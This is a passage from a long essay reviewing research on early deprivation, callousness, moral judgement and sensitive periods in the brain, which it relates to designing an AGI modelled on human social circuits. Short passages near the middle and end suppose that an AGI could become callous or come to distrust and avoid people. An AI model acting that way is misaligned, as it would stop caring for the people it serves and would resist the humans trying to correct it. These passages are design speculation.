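Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, sent a questionnaire on these traits to the families in the British adoption project shortly after the children turned 15. Parents gave 135 adoptees an average score of 26, while 117 adoptees gave themselves an average of 20. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, cite 21 for parents' ratings and 24 for adolescents' own as the thresholds for an elevated score in the general population. The average score was therefore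 elevated when parents rated the adoptees, but not when the adoptees rated themselves. Teenagers may understate their own callousness, but parents can mistake awkwardness for indifference, and Kumsta and colleagues do not favour either report.

The length of deprivation did not clearly predict callousness. The fifth of adoptees with the highest callousness scores had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the rest. But Pasalich and colleagues describe another analysis, of adoptees who had long stays. Parents gave higher callousness scores to those who had developed one of the distinctive problems, such as quasi-autism or overfriendliness, than to those who had not. The adolescents' own ratings again showed no difference. So the callousness that parents saw went together with other social difficulties, and some parents may have been rating the same difficulties twice.

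Adoptees who were still overfriendly in their twenties also scored as more callous than the others. Apparently someone can approach everybody while caring little about any of them. However, in a clinical sample of 20 overfriendly children from various kinds of care, all 15 who were also withdrawn from their caregivers had marked callous-unemotional traits, and none of the other five did.

The Bucharest trial provides better evidence that early care makes a difference. Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, assessed 95 children from the trial at age 12, along with 50 who had never lived in an institution. The children from institutions scored higher for callous-unemotional traits, but boys in the foster care group scored lower than boys in the care-as-usual group. Each of these two groups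 had only about 25 boys, and a benefit found in only one sex is more likely to be due to chance than one found in the whole sample. Pasalich and colleagues add that a history of institutional care did not predict extreme scores (more than two standard deviations above the average).

In the statistical analysis, the boys' benefit depended on how caregivers responded when a boy was upset, not on how warm they were. If those responses caused the benefit, the experience that matters is having somebody notice the child's distress and do something about it. But the researchers only assigned boys to families and didn't control how caregivers responded. A boy's callousness may instead have affected his foster mother's behaviour, because a boy who never shows distress gives her little to respond to.

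Callousness often goes with aggression and delinquency, but of the 22 British adoptees whose parents rated them most callous, 19 did not have conduct disorder, a diagnosis that covers persistent violence, theft, deceit and serious rule-breaking. Only seven of 120 adoptees had the diagnosis. This is the closest the project comes to measuring honesty and respect for norms, and the results are reassuring. Colvert, Rutter and colleagues, in *Emotional difficulties in early adolescence following severe early deprivation*, also found that emotional difficulties increased between the ages of 6 and 11, while conduct problems did not.

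Kumsta and colleagues suggest that protective families may have kept callousness from turning into bad behaviour. If so, good conduct in a supportive home is weak evidence of how much a person cares.

### Understanding harm

*Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* (Baez, Herrera and colleagues, 2018) compared 35 boys living in institutions with 22 living with their biological families, with both groups averaging about 16 years old. The boys judged stories in which someone did or did not intend harm, and did or did not cause it. The two groups judged deliberate harm and failed attempts similarly, but the boys from institutions condemned accidental harm more severely. Group membership accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation in judgements of accidental harm, a large effect. Children of about four also tend to judge by the outcome, and they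 learn to excuse accidents between the ages of 5 and 11.

The boys from institutions reported as much concern for the victims as the others did. They were worse at judging people's thoughts or feelings from pictures of their eyes, and boys who did badly on this test judged accidents more harshly. So they seem to have disliked harm as much as the others did and to have misjudged who was to blame. But the boys could have reported concern they didn't feel, and they were still in institutions, so the result may not be due to their earliest years.

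Younger children adopted from institutions also have trouble understanding other people's beliefs. *False belief and emotion understanding in post-institutionalized children* compared groups of 40 children and tested whether each child understood that another person can believe something untrue. The adopted children did worse than children living with their birth parents, even after the researchers controlled for verbal ability.

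In *Brain signatures of moral sensitivity in adolescents with early social deprivation*, Escobar, Huepe and colleagues tested 19 adopted adolescents in Chile who had been through at least six months of deprivation and 18 who had grown up in their biological families. They excluded anyone with a marked cognitive deficit. The two groups were equally good at telling deliberate harm from accidents, but when they saw someone hurt a person on purpose, the adopted group had weaker electrical activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the insula. Perhaps the harm bothered them less, but the experiment tested whether they recognised it and didn't measure how much they minded.

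### Rewards, friends and children

Brain imaging doesn't clearly show whether early deprivation changes what people value. *Childhood maltreatment, latent vulnerability and the shift to preventative psychiatry* describes a study in which 12 Romanian adoptees had an unusually weak response in the ventral striatum, an area involved in reward, while they expected to win money. In another study, 38 young people adopted from abroad responded less to happy faces in the same area than 31 others did. If smiles are less rewarding to someone, Byrnes's Approval Reward would have less effect on them. But the weak response to money suggests a general dulling of reward rather than a loss of interest in people. The groups also differed in other ways, such as mental health, that could explain the results.

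Studies of friendship mostly measure social success. *Peer Problems Among Postinstitutionalized, Internationally Adopted Children* (Pitula, DePasquale and colleagues) followed 78 children who had left institutions at 17 to 36 months. At age six, they had more trouble with other children, according to teachers and trained observers. *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence* (Humphreys, Miron and colleagues, 2018) assessed 12-year-olds in Bucharest in seven areas of life. For one of these areas, caregivers rated the children on eight kinds of considerate behaviour. In the foster care group, 56 per cent did well in at least six areas, compared with 23 per cent of the care-as-usual group. The other areas included school, health and smoking, so the number of areas in which children did well could have risen without any change in how much they cared about others.

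Parenting is better evidence of values, because caring for a small child brings little reward to someone indifferent to its welfare. In the 1980s, David Quinton and Michael Rutter interviewed young women who had spent part of their childhood in London children's homes. Those who had become mothers had serious difficulties with parenting more often than women from similar neighbourhoods, but did much better if they had a supportive partner. This suggests that many of them cared about their children but could not cope alone. Alternatively, the more caring women may have found better partners.

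Trust games are hard to interpret for the same reason. One player chooses whether to give money to another, who can then return a larger sum or keep it all. A player who gives the money may be generous, lonely or hoping for a profit. In *The Effect of Social Exclusion on Trust Among Youth Orphaned by HIV/AIDS*, orphans trusted their partner in 64 to 76 per cent of rounds and other young people in 56 to 58 per cent, but the orphans had not necessarily lived in institutions.

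### Learning how much to share

In a dictator game, one player decides who gets what and the other can only accept it, so the first player can't expect to gain materially from being generous. Safra and colleagues (2016) ran a version with 39 six- and seven-year-olds from two neighbourhoods of a Romanian city, and those from the harsher neighbourhood were less generous to a stranger. These children were growing up in families, however, so the difference may reflect what people around them considered normal.

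Ordinary upbringing affects how much children share. *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2013) tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults in six societies, including foragers, herders and city dwellers. When being generous meant giving something up, children in all six societies became less generous as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged as children's behaviour moved towards that of the adults around them. When children could be generous without giving anything up, they became more generous with age in every society, and the societies differed little.

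House and colleagues later studied the role of norms in eight societies. Adults' choices in a dictator game followed what other members of their society considered correct. The researchers also showed each of more than 800 children, aged 4 to 17, one of three videos that presented different norms for the game. *How to become good* reports that the youngest children understood the videos but largely ignored them, whereas by six to eight, children tended to do what their video recommended. Differences between societies appeared at about eight to ten, according to ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019).

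Children's willingness to help when they lose nothing by it thus seems to develop in much the same way everywhere, while they seem to learn from their society how much to sacrifice. The games cannot show whether children come to value fairness for its own sake. A child who shares because she saw it recommended in a video may want approval and still wish she had kept everything.

The timing may explain why so few British adoptees had conduct disorder. All of them left Romania before the age of four, so they were already living with British families when they began to follow norms. If deprivation had left their sensitivity to norms intact, they would have picked up British norms much as other children do. Researchers could test whether it did by showing House's videos to children adopted from institutions.

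### Why feral children cannot settle the matter

Children who grew up with almost no human company provide only weak evidence about whether deprivation changes what people value. The best-documented is Victor of Aveyron, a boy of about 12 who came out of the woods in southern France in 1800. His teacher, the doctor Jean Itard, once punished him for work he had done well, to see whether he had a sense of justice. Victor bit him, and Itard was delighted because he took the bite as evidence of one. But an animal may also bite when grabbed unexpectedly, and nobody knew how long Victor had been alone or what had happened to him before.

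Other cases have similar problems. Genie, whom Los Angeles authorities found in 1970 at age 13, had spent most of her life tied up in a room, where her father beat her for making noise. Her difficulties could have come from isolation, violence, malnutrition or a disability she was born with. The story of Kamala and Amala, two Indian girls supposedly raised by wolves, rests largely on one missionary's account, and later investigators have concluded that he made much of it up. Some of these children may also have behaved strangely already, which could be why their parents abandoned them. Without a record of their early development, no one can say what isolation changed.

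### Three explanations of the harm

The harm that researchers did find has at least three possible explanations, which make different predictions about late recovery.

| Explanation | When late help should work | What the harm should look like |
|---|---|---|
| The child missed an input that development relies on | Only if the right input arrives while the brain can still use it | Specific deficits that are of no use anywhere |
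| A harsh childhood triggered a prepared response | When the child meets convincing signs of a safer world, perhaps only at certain ages | A set of traits that would help in harsh surroundings |
| Early habits provoked reactions that kept the habits going | At any age, once people react differently | Problems that build up and vary with the company |

McLaughlin, Sheridan and Nelson favour the missing-input explanation. They propose that a lack of stimulation and company limits early forms of learning, including learning which things go together, and that the brain then prunes its connections too soon. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* traces a path from deprivation, through poorer associative learning, to social problems in the Bucharest children at about 12. The predictors in Byrnes's circuit also learn by association, so a child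 who learned associations poorly might be slow to connect a friend's face with a friend's feelings. The missing-input explanation fits the lower IQs in childhood and the lasting autistic features. But it can fit almost any result about recovery unless its supporters say in advance which input is missing and up to what age the brain can use it.

The psychologists Jay Belsky and Laurence Steinberg and the anthropologist Patricia Draper proposed the best-known version of the prepared-response explanation in 1991. In their account, children use roughly their first five to seven years to predict what their adult lives will be like. A girl with harsh or unreliable parents learns to expect that people cannot be trusted and that relationships will not last. She matures and has sex early, and invests less in her partners and children. In a dangerous world, this may have been the best way to leave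 descendants.

Marco Del Giudice, Bruce Ellis and Elizabeth Shirtcliff extended the idea in 2011 with their adaptive calibration model, in which the body's stress system collects information about danger and support during childhood and settles into one of four patterns. One, the "unemotional" pattern, combines weak reactions to stress with low empathy. The model predicts this pattern after severe stress, and mostly in boys.

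Some of the evidence fits. The institutionalized Bucharest children had more callous-unemotional traits, and foster care reduced these traits in boys. Humphreys and colleagues also found that the 12-year-olds who were doing badly had weaker physical reactions to stress. A Danish team led by Grete Teilmann reported in 2006 that children adopted from abroad entered puberty abnormally early far more often than Danish-born children, although rapid catch-up growth could explain this.

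But low IQ and autistic features would not help anyone in a harsh world, and in a dangerous one wariness would be more useful than friendliness to strangers. Natural selection also had little opportunity to prepare infants for an orphanage, because for most of human history an infant with no regular caregiver would have died. Supporters could reply that having several changing caregivers was more common, and that overfriendliness is a sensible response to it. They would need to show that adoptees with these traits do better than other people in some harsh setting.

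Pasalich and colleagues describe a learned counterpart to this response. Some callous children seem to have been emotionally reactive at first and to have switched off their feelings to cope with abuse. This reduces their distress for a while but later interferes with their relationships.

It can also start the cycle that the third explanation describes. A callous and aggressive child strains foster parents, the placement breaks down, and the loss gives the child another reason not to care. Guyon-Harris, Humphreys and colleagues, in *Disinhibited Social Engagement Disorder in Early Childhood Predicts Reduced Competence*, found that Bucharest children who had been overfriendly when small were doing less well at 12, even if they were no longer overfriendly. Perhaps other children had already learned to avoid them, though early overfriendliness may instead have been a sign of more severe deprivation.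 A cycle is also consistent with the rise in emotional difficulties between 6 and 11, and with the recovery of Harlow's isolated monkeys once they had companions that did not attack them.

However, a cycle cannot explain how the habits began, since many adoptees already had problems when they arrived in Britain. It also explains quasi-autism poorly, since a supportive family should have broken the cycle.

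Each of these explanations could be right about a different kind of harm. Missing input is the most convincing explanation for quasi-autism, and a cycle of reactions seems a good explanation for emotional problems that appear late. A prepared response is most plausible for callousness, where the evidence is also most limited. Foster care's effect on boys doesn't show which explanation is right, because a foster family supplies missing experience, signals a safer world and reacts more kindly, all at the same time.

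### What a copied circuit would inherit

If the harm comes from missing input, a designer who copied the circuits for compassion would also need to find out which experiences those circuits require to work. The Bucharest result suggests looking at what happens when the learner is in distress, which a designer focused only on providing friendly company might overlook.

If callousness is a prepared response to a harsh childhood, a faithful copy of the brain's circuits would be more dangerous, because it would include the instructions for becoming callous. A designer checking for faults would find none, since those instructions would be part of the normal design, and training that resembled a harsh childhood could activate them by accident. Removing them might also remove the good response to good care, because the same circuits may produce both, and as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has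 pointed out, kindness works only on a creature built to respond to it.

If an AGI's habits sustain themselves, its designer would have to consider how people treat it as well as what it experiences at the start. An AGI that was clumsy or pushy at first might make people suspicious, and learn from their reactions that people are hostile. Introducing it to people who had never dealt with it might reveal the problem where inspecting its inborn circuits would not, since a habit that depends on people's reactions should weaken when those reactions change.

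## What opens and closes a sensitive period in the brain?

If a child has missed an experience that development relies on, late help may work only while the brain can still use it. Neuroscientists understand this limit best in the visual cortex of young animals. There, the sensitive period opens when inhibitory cells mature. Visual input then reshapes the connections, and several molecular brakes later make further change difficult. Mice may have similar sensitive periods for social learning, but the experiments conflict, and nobody has shown that people have them.

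### Closing one eye

Signals from the two eyes mostly first meet in the primary visual cortex, where they compete for influence over the same neurons. In a mouse, each half of this area normally responds about twice as strongly to the opposite eye as to the eye on its own side. According to *Synaptic plasticity onto inhibitory neurons as a mechanism for ocular dominance plasticity*, this balance is easy to shift for about ten days, starting around the 20th day after birth. If experimenters keep one eye closed for several days during that time, responses to the closed eye weaken, and responses to the open eye later strengthen. The animal continues to see poorly through the deprived eye, though the eye itself is healthy.

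Children can lose sight in the same way. The review *Autism: A “Critical Period” Disorder?* explains that abnormal input to one eye in infancy permanently reduces its acuity unless doctors correct the problem during childhood. The same disturbance does much less harm, or none, in an adult.

### What opens the window

The sensitive period begins when neurons that release GABA, a chemical that makes other neurons less likely to fire, have matured enough. Before then, closing an eye has little effect on the young cortex. The most important of these neurons here are the parvalbumin cells, which act on the cell bodies of their target neurons and so control how strongly those neurons respond.

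In 1998 Takao Hensch and colleagues tested mice whose genetic defect left them short of GABA. Closing one eye did not shift the responses in the mice's cortex. *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* recounts that a benzodiazepine, a sedative that strengthens the effect of GABA, restored both inhibition and the ability to change. Two years later Michela Fagiolini and Hensch reported that the drug worked in these mice at any age, so their sensitive period could still begin well into adulthood. The drug also started the period early in normal mice. But mutant mice that received it when young no longer responded to eye closure as adults, just like normal adults. The sensitive period apparently opens only once, when inhibition reaches a certain level, whatever the animal's age.

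*Chondroitin Sulfate Is Required for Onset and Offset of Critical Period Plasticity* describes two proteins, BDNF and Otx2, that make parvalbumin cells mature sooner and the critical period open earlier. In mice that lack Otx2, these cells stay immature and the critical period does not open.

A common explanation for why more inhibition allows more change is that weakly inhibited neurons keep firing long after almost any input, so neither eye has an advantage. With stronger inhibition, only strong, well-timed signals make a neuron fire, and the eye that sends them can win the competition.

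### What closes it

As parvalbumin cells mature, a mesh of proteins and sugar chains called a perineuronal net forms around them. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues injected the visual cortex of adult rats with chondroitinase, an enzyme that breaks down the sugar chains. Closing an eye then shifted the cortex's responses again. In 2006 his group gave the enzyme to adult rats that had grown up with one eye closed, opened that eye and closed the good one. The deprived eye recovered normal acuity.

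Researchers have found several other brakes on plasticity. *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity* lists a receptor that stops nerve fibres from growing, and chemical changes in the proteins that package DNA. Mice without the receptor stay plastic into adulthood, and a drug that interferes with the chemical changes reopens the sensitive period. According to the review, the evidence that inhibition opens the sensitive period is very convincing, but it is less certain that further growth of inhibition closes it.

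Myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, is another brake. In *Oligodendrocytes and myelin limit neuronal plasticity in visual cortex*, Xin, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) prevented adolescent mice from forming new oligodendrocytes, the cells that make myelin. When these mice were adults, closing one eye for a few days weakened the visual cortex's responses to that eye, which normally happens only in adolescents.

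Removing just one of these brakes has an effect, so they can't each be enough to hold the window shut alone. Their effects probably add up, or some of them depend on others. Chondroitin sulfate, the sugar chain that the enzyme digests, also helps to open the window as well as close it. An animal that never had any might therefore have no window instead of an endless one.

Experience helps close sensitive periods. Animals that grow up in complete darkness stay sensitive to eye closure for longer than usual, and Xin and colleagues found that what adolescent mice see affects how fast their oligodendrocytes mature. The timing of sensitive periods also differs between brain regions. *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* suggests that higher functions such as language may depend on the sensitive periods for lower functions opening and closing in the right order.

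### Isolated young mice

In 2012 Manabu Makinodan and colleagues reported what looked like a critical period for social contact. They isolated mice for two weeks from weaning, at 21 days old. These mice later did badly on a task that required choosing the place they had not just visited. The oligodendrocytes in their prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and social behaviour, had fewer branches and made thinner myelin.

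Isolation that began after day 35 had neither effect, according to *White-Matter Repair as a Novel Therapeutic Target for Early Adversity*. *White Matter Plasticity Keeps the Brain in Tune* adds that mice isolated from day 21 to day 65 were no worse off than those isolated only until day 35. These results are much better evidence of a sensitive period than the orphanage studies could provide. Makinodan's team also traced part of the mechanism. Isolation reduced a signal that nerve fibres send to oligodendrocytes, and mice whose oligodendrocytes could not receive the signal developed similar problems.

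*Effects of the mode of re-socialization after juvenile social isolation* (Makinodan, Ikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared different companions for isolated mice and found that those housed with normally raised mice recovered both their myelin and their performance. The damage had at first seemed permanent because it remained after isolated mice returned to living in a group, but their companions in that group had also been isolated. Harlow and Suomi's monkeys had likewise needed socially competent partners to recover. The period is therefore sensitive rather than critical.

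Later isolation can also be harmful. *Adaptive myelination from fish to man* mentions an independent study in which eight weeks alone in adulthood also reduced myelin in the prefrontal cortex. The social effects of early isolation may be fairly narrow. In *NARP-related alterations in the excitatory and inhibitory circuitry of socially isolated mice*, mice isolated as juveniles were as interested in another mouse as their group-housed littermates, but could not tell a stranger from a mouse they had already met. Even so, earlier work summarized in *Continued post-weaning social isolation is associated with persistent, sex-specific changes in sociability* found lasting effects from isolation right after weaning and weaker effects from later isolation.

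### Learning from company

Gül Dölen's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has studied a different kind of window, in which young mice learn to like whatever they associate with company. Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, let each mouse explore two kinds of bedding for half an hour. The mouse then spent 24 hours with its cage mates on one kind and 24 hours alone on the other, and finally chose between them again. The score was

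time on the social bedding afterwards ÷ time on the same bedding before

A mouse that went from 15 minutes to 18 would score 1.2, and one that had learned nothing would score about 1.

The experimenters tested male mice at 14 ages from 21 to 112 days. Scores peaked at day 42, around sexual maturity, and then declined until the preference disappeared at day 98. Females followed much the same course. Mice of 42 and 98 days were equally good at learning to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so the older ones had not lost the general ability to connect places with rewards. But a curve that the laboratory later fitted to the scores explained only 11 per cent of the variation between mice, so age was far from the only influence.

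The decline coincided with a change in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward. Oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals in the brain, weakens certain connections in the nucleus accumbens, and this effect was much stronger at day 40 than at day 90. MDMA (ecstasy) causes neurons to release oxytocin. Adult mice that received one dose learned to prefer the social bedding when tested two days later. The effect lasted at least two weeks and was gone by four weeks. It did not occur if the mice were alone when they received the drug, or if the experimenters blocked their oxytocin receptors.

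Dölen's group then tried four more drugs, as Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) describe in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*. All four reopened the critical period in adult male mice, and drugs whose effects last longer in people generally kept it open longer.

| Drug | How long people feel the effects | How long adult mice could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Two days, but not a week |
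| Psilocybin | 3 to 6 hours | Two weeks, but not three |
| MDMA | 3 to 6 hours | Two weeks, but not four |
| LSD | 8 to 10 hours | Three weeks, but not four |
| Ibogaine | 36 to 72 hours | At least four weeks |

The drugs act on different receptors, so Nardou and colleagues looked for an effect the drugs share downstream of those receptors. They found 65 genes whose activity in the nucleus accumbens differed between mice with an open window and mice with a closed one. Many of these genes affect the extracellular matrix, the material between cells, which includes perineuronal nets. The researchers therefore suggest that psychedelics could be a "master key" to many critical periods. This is speculative, because a change in gene activity does not show that the matrix had kept the window closed.

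### Do the results hold up?

Five laboratories in the San Francisco Bay Area tested the claim about psilocybin together and found no effect on social reward learning, as Lu, White and colleagues (2025) report in *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin’s effects on mouse behavior*. In three of the laboratories, mice aged 34 to 41 days learned to prefer the place where they had been with other mice, and mice aged 88 to 106 days did not, which supports the existence of the window. The other two laboratories could not get even the juveniles to learn reliably. The three successful laboratories then gave adults psilocybin four days before the experiment began, and the adults did not learn in any of them.

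This failure to replicate is serious, but the experiment did not exactly repeat the original. Lu and colleagues used 2 milligrams per kilogram, nearly seven times the original dose. They also trained the mice in one-hour sessions, after three days alone, instead of leaving them on each bedding for a full day. They did not test MDMA, so the MDMA result, which has the most detailed mechanism behind it, remains open. Some scientists quoted in The Transmitter's *Psychedelics research in rodents has a behavior problem* blame simple behavioural tests, which can give different results depending on the lighting or who handles the animal. If they are right, this problem weakens the original finding as much as it weakens the failed replication.

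Experiments in Kraków raise a more basic doubt about whether adult mice have lost the ability at all. In *Establishment of a social conditioned place preference paradigm*, Harda, Chrószcz and colleagues (2022) confirmed that eight-week-old females learned from one day in company and one day alone, but 14-week-old females did not. When the training lasted six days instead of two, the older females learned as well, but only if their companions were sisters they had lived with since birth. They did not learn with unrelated females, even after sharing a cage with them for about eight weeks.

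The same group later tested both sexes with the six-day training and found nearly the reverse of the original age pattern (Misiołek, Chrószcz and colleagues, 2025, *Adolescent mice exhibit lower reward sensitivity than adults*). Among adults, 71 per cent increased their preference by more than the average for all the mice, compared with 39 per cent at about 38 days old and 46 per cent at about 43 days. Adolescents also learned less from tasty food, so the difference was not specific to company. However, the mice's initial liking for one bedding or the other strongly affected the results, and most of the age differences were no longer significant among mice that had first preferred the bedding later paired with isolation.

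Several laboratories have found that adult mice learn little from brief social training. It is doubtful whether they learn less than adolescents when training lasts longer. Only Dölen's group has reported that psilocybin has any effect.

### What about people?

Humans have a well-established critical period for vision, but nobody has found a human counterpart to either of the social windows found in mice. Clinton Canal, a pharmaceutical scientist who was not involved in the psychedelics research, told The Transmitter that it is unclear whether people have the same period for social learning.

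Even if they do, it may not explain what happened to the children in Romania's orphanages. Misiołek and colleagues estimate that days 28 to 55 in a mouse correspond to ages 10 to 19 in a person. A human version of the window that peaks at day 42 would then fall in the middle of adolescence, and a human version of Makinodan's window, from day 21 to 35, would fall mostly in late childhood. The British adoptees had all left Romania before they were four.

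Researchers also cannot do the experiments that would settle the question, such as isolating children at chosen ages or injecting enzymes into their brains. Trials of psychedelic therapy do not settle it either, because a patient's depression could lift without a critical period reopening.

### Why would evolution close a window?

A learner that uses evidence sensibly will change less and less as it gets older, even if no sensitive period in its brain has closed. An animal that could keep learning would still seem better off than one that could not.

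Suppose a young animal has to estimate the chance that an encounter with one of its own kind will be friendly. To begin with, it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives

estimate = (friendly encounters + 1) ÷ (all encounters + 2)

Before any encounters, a young animal's estimate is 1/2. If the first ten are all friendly, it rises to 11/12, or about 0.92. An older animal that has had 50 encounters, half of them friendly, also has an estimate of 1/2 (26/52). Ten friendly encounters in a row raise it only to 36/62, or about 0.58. The same evidence changes the younger animal's estimate about five times as much. The older animal would need 260 friendly encounters in a row to reach 0.92.

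Acting on an estimate also takes time. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* summarises a 2011 model of this by Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan. In the model, an animal does not know which of two worlds it lives in, for example a safe one or a dangerous one. At each step it can either look for another clue or develop a little further towards a body that suits one of the worlds, for example by gaining speed or armour. Its success depends on how well its body fits the world when development ends. The best strategy is usually to collect clues first and build afterwards. Animals whose early clues all agree can stop looking sooner, so sensitive periods may end at different ages even within a species.

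Rebuilding also uses resources. Imagine an animal whose habits suit a hostile world, but which now thinks its world is 75 per cent likely to be friendly. Suitable habits bring in one unit of food a month and unsuitable ones bring in none, so changing would gain the animal half a unit a month on average. If the change uses up six units, the animal gains overall only if it has more than 12 months to live. A young animal should therefore change its habits, while an old one with the same belief should keep them.

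None of these models assumes a sensitive period. As *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* explains, one emerges when animals do best by giving early clues more weight than later ones, and a critical period is the extreme case in which later clues have no effect. Critical periods seem to require a fairly stable world. In Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022), *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, the world can change while the animal is still developing, and the best strategy never ignores new clues completely.

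Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021), in *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, found that sensitive periods can also evolve late in development, but only if cues become more reliable as the animal grows. On this account, a sensitive period in adolescence would make sense if other adolescents are a better guide than parents to the society the animal will live in as an adult.

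The models explain why closing a sensitive period might be advantageous, but not how the brain does it. Natural selection could have produced a molecular brake because the brake saves energy or protects skills that already work. It could also have left the learning mechanism unchanged, since accumulated evidence slows change anyway.

### Brake or entrenchment?

A sensitive period may close because a brake, such as a perineuronal net, has reduced the brain's ability to change. It may also only look closed because earlier learning limits the effect of later experience. The older animal in the Bayesian example is entrenched in this second sense, since it has the same learning rule as the younger one. Fear can entrench a belief much more firmly, because an animal that expects hostility and avoids all company never has the 260 encounters that might change its mind.

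Eye-closure experiments and social tests that compare two ages cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict that older animals change less. To separate them, experimenters have to vary the brake and the animal's history independently in animals past the usual closing age.

| Animals | New learning if a brake closed the window | New learning if the animals are entrenched |
|---|---|---|
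| Ordinary early experience, brake intact | Little | Little |
| Ordinary early experience, brake removed | Much more | Still little |
| No relevant early experience, brake intact | Little | Nearly normal |

Experience can make the last row harder to interpret by helping to build the brake, as it does in the visual cortex. Animals without experience might then learn late because their brake never formed. If these animals do learn late, and experienced animals also learn once the brake is removed, then experience put the brake in place.

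The enzyme experiments show a brake on plasticity in the visual cortex, and entrenchment may add to it. Pizzorusso's group removed the nets and also closed the good eye, which makes sense if the good eye's established connections would otherwise have kept outcompeting the other eye's.

The experiment is harder to do with social behaviour, because withholding company until adulthood harms the animal in other ways. Giving adults more training, as Harda and colleagues did, is easier but less conclusive. Their older mice did eventually learn, so no brake had blocked learning completely, but a partial brake could explain why they learned more slowly. Earlier learning about the bedding could not have interfered, because the bedding was new to them. They may also have found company less rewarding than younger mice do, in which case the reward had changed rather than their ability to learn from it.

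Someone copying the human design would need to know which kind of closure it contains. A brake is a component that takes effect on a schedule, and a designer could leave it out or include it. Without it, the system might stay open to correction but also remain vulnerable to bad influences at any age. A designer who included it would have to make sure that the right experiences came before it took effect, and could perhaps release it if something had gone wrong.

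Designers could not prevent entrenchment by leaving out a component, because it results from learning and from acting on what was learned. If a system had come to distrust people in this way, raising its learning rate would not help much as long as it avoided them. Its designers would have to arrange encounters, possibly a great many, that it could not easily avoid or explain away.

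## Which features of an upbringing are needed, and how much of each?

Studies that varied one part of care at a time suggest that young children need people who respond to them, conversation, and a group of caregivers small and stable enough for them to get to know. Other features of a modern Western childhood seem optional. Differences between ordinary families have little lasting effect on adult personality, which at first seems to conflict with the harm that orphanages do.

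### Comfort and response

A parent who picks up a crying baby provides touch, warmth, movement, a familiar face and a response, all at once. Harlow's experiments with cloth mothers showed that infant monkeys value contact even with something that never responds. In 1990, Elizabeth Anisfeld and colleagues came close to testing contact in human babies. They randomly assigned low-income mothers in New York to receive either a soft carrier that holds a baby against the chest or a plastic infant seat. At 13 months, 83 per cent of the carrier babies were securely attached, compared with 38 per cent of the others. But the mothers with carriers had also become more responsive to their babies' sounds, so touch may have helped mainly by making the mothers more attentive.

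To isolate the effect of a responsive environment, experimenters can give two infants the same events but let only one control when they happen. Susan Mineka, Megan Gunnar and Maribeth Champoux did this with infant rhesus monkeys in 1986. One group could work levers and chains to get food, water and treats. Another group received the same things at the same times, whatever they did. The monkeys with control later showed less fear of a frightening toy and explored more.

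Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West used a similar design with eight-month-old babies in 2003. They told mothers through headphones when to smile, move closer and touch their baby. Some mothers got the signal just after their baby had made a sound. The others got it on a schedule copied from the first group, so their babies received as much attention, but not in reply to their own sounds. Only the babies who received replies began to make more speech-like sounds. The experiment shows that replies help babies learn, but it lasted only one session, so it can't show that development fails without them.

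### Fewer and steadier caregivers

A team of Russian and American researchers tried to separate the effects of responsive care from those of stable care in three "Baby Homes" in St. Petersburg, state institutions for children up to age four. The homes provided adequate food, medicine and toys, so the main thing the children lacked was attention.

In *The Effects of Improving Caregiving on Early Development*, Groark, McCall and colleagues describe orphanage care before it was improved. During three hours of observation, staff spent 2.3 minutes responding to the behavior of infants under three months, and 1.1 minutes for older infants. They left babies crying for 10 to 12 minutes and fed them in silence. They avoided showing affection partly because they believed it would make it harder for the children to adapt to harsher orphanages later. Long shifts, long holidays and regular moves to new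 wards meant a child could have 60 to 100 caregivers in two years and rarely saw the same one two days in a row.

One home carried on as before. In the second, staff had 25 days of classes on how to be warmer, follow the child's lead and respond to its signals. Supervisors then watched them at work and gave feedback. The feedback may have been important, since *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children* reports that workshops without supervision can fail to improve skills. The third home gave its staff the same training. It also split each group of about 12 children in two and gave each half two main caregivers, at least one of whom was there for most of the day. Children no longer moved to new wards, and they played with their caregivers without interruption for two hours a day. Children who stayed longer than a year and a half still had about 30 caregivers.

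Hawk, McCall and colleagues (2018), in *Caregiver Sensitivity and Consistency and Children's Prior Family Experience*, followed 285 children who had no severe disabilities. The simplest comparison is between the 195 who came straight from hospital in their first three months. Examiners gave each child a developmental quotient, which is

age at which children typically perform this well ÷ the child's actual age × 100

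A ten-month-old who can do what is typical at six months scores 60. The table shows how many points the children gained or lost per month.

| Ability | No change | Training only | Training and steadier staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional | −2.2 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Communication | −2.7 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| Cognitive, relative to the unchanged home | 0 | +3.2 | +1.9 |

At these rates, a child's social score would fall by 13 points in six months in the unchanged home and rise by 19 in the third home. With training only, the changes in social skills and communication were too small to distinguish from zero. Training alone helped cognitive development about as much as both measures together, but adding steadier staff further improved social development. Hawk and colleagues infer that sensitive care matters more for cognitive development, while consistent care matters more for social and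 emotional development.

However, there was only one home of each kind, and the researchers did not assign children to them at random, so other differences between the homes could have contributed. The children in the two changed homes also started with social scores about 15 points lower, and very low scores tend to rise anyway. That tendency could explain why children in the third home caught up with those in the unchanged one, but not why they then moved 15 points ahead.

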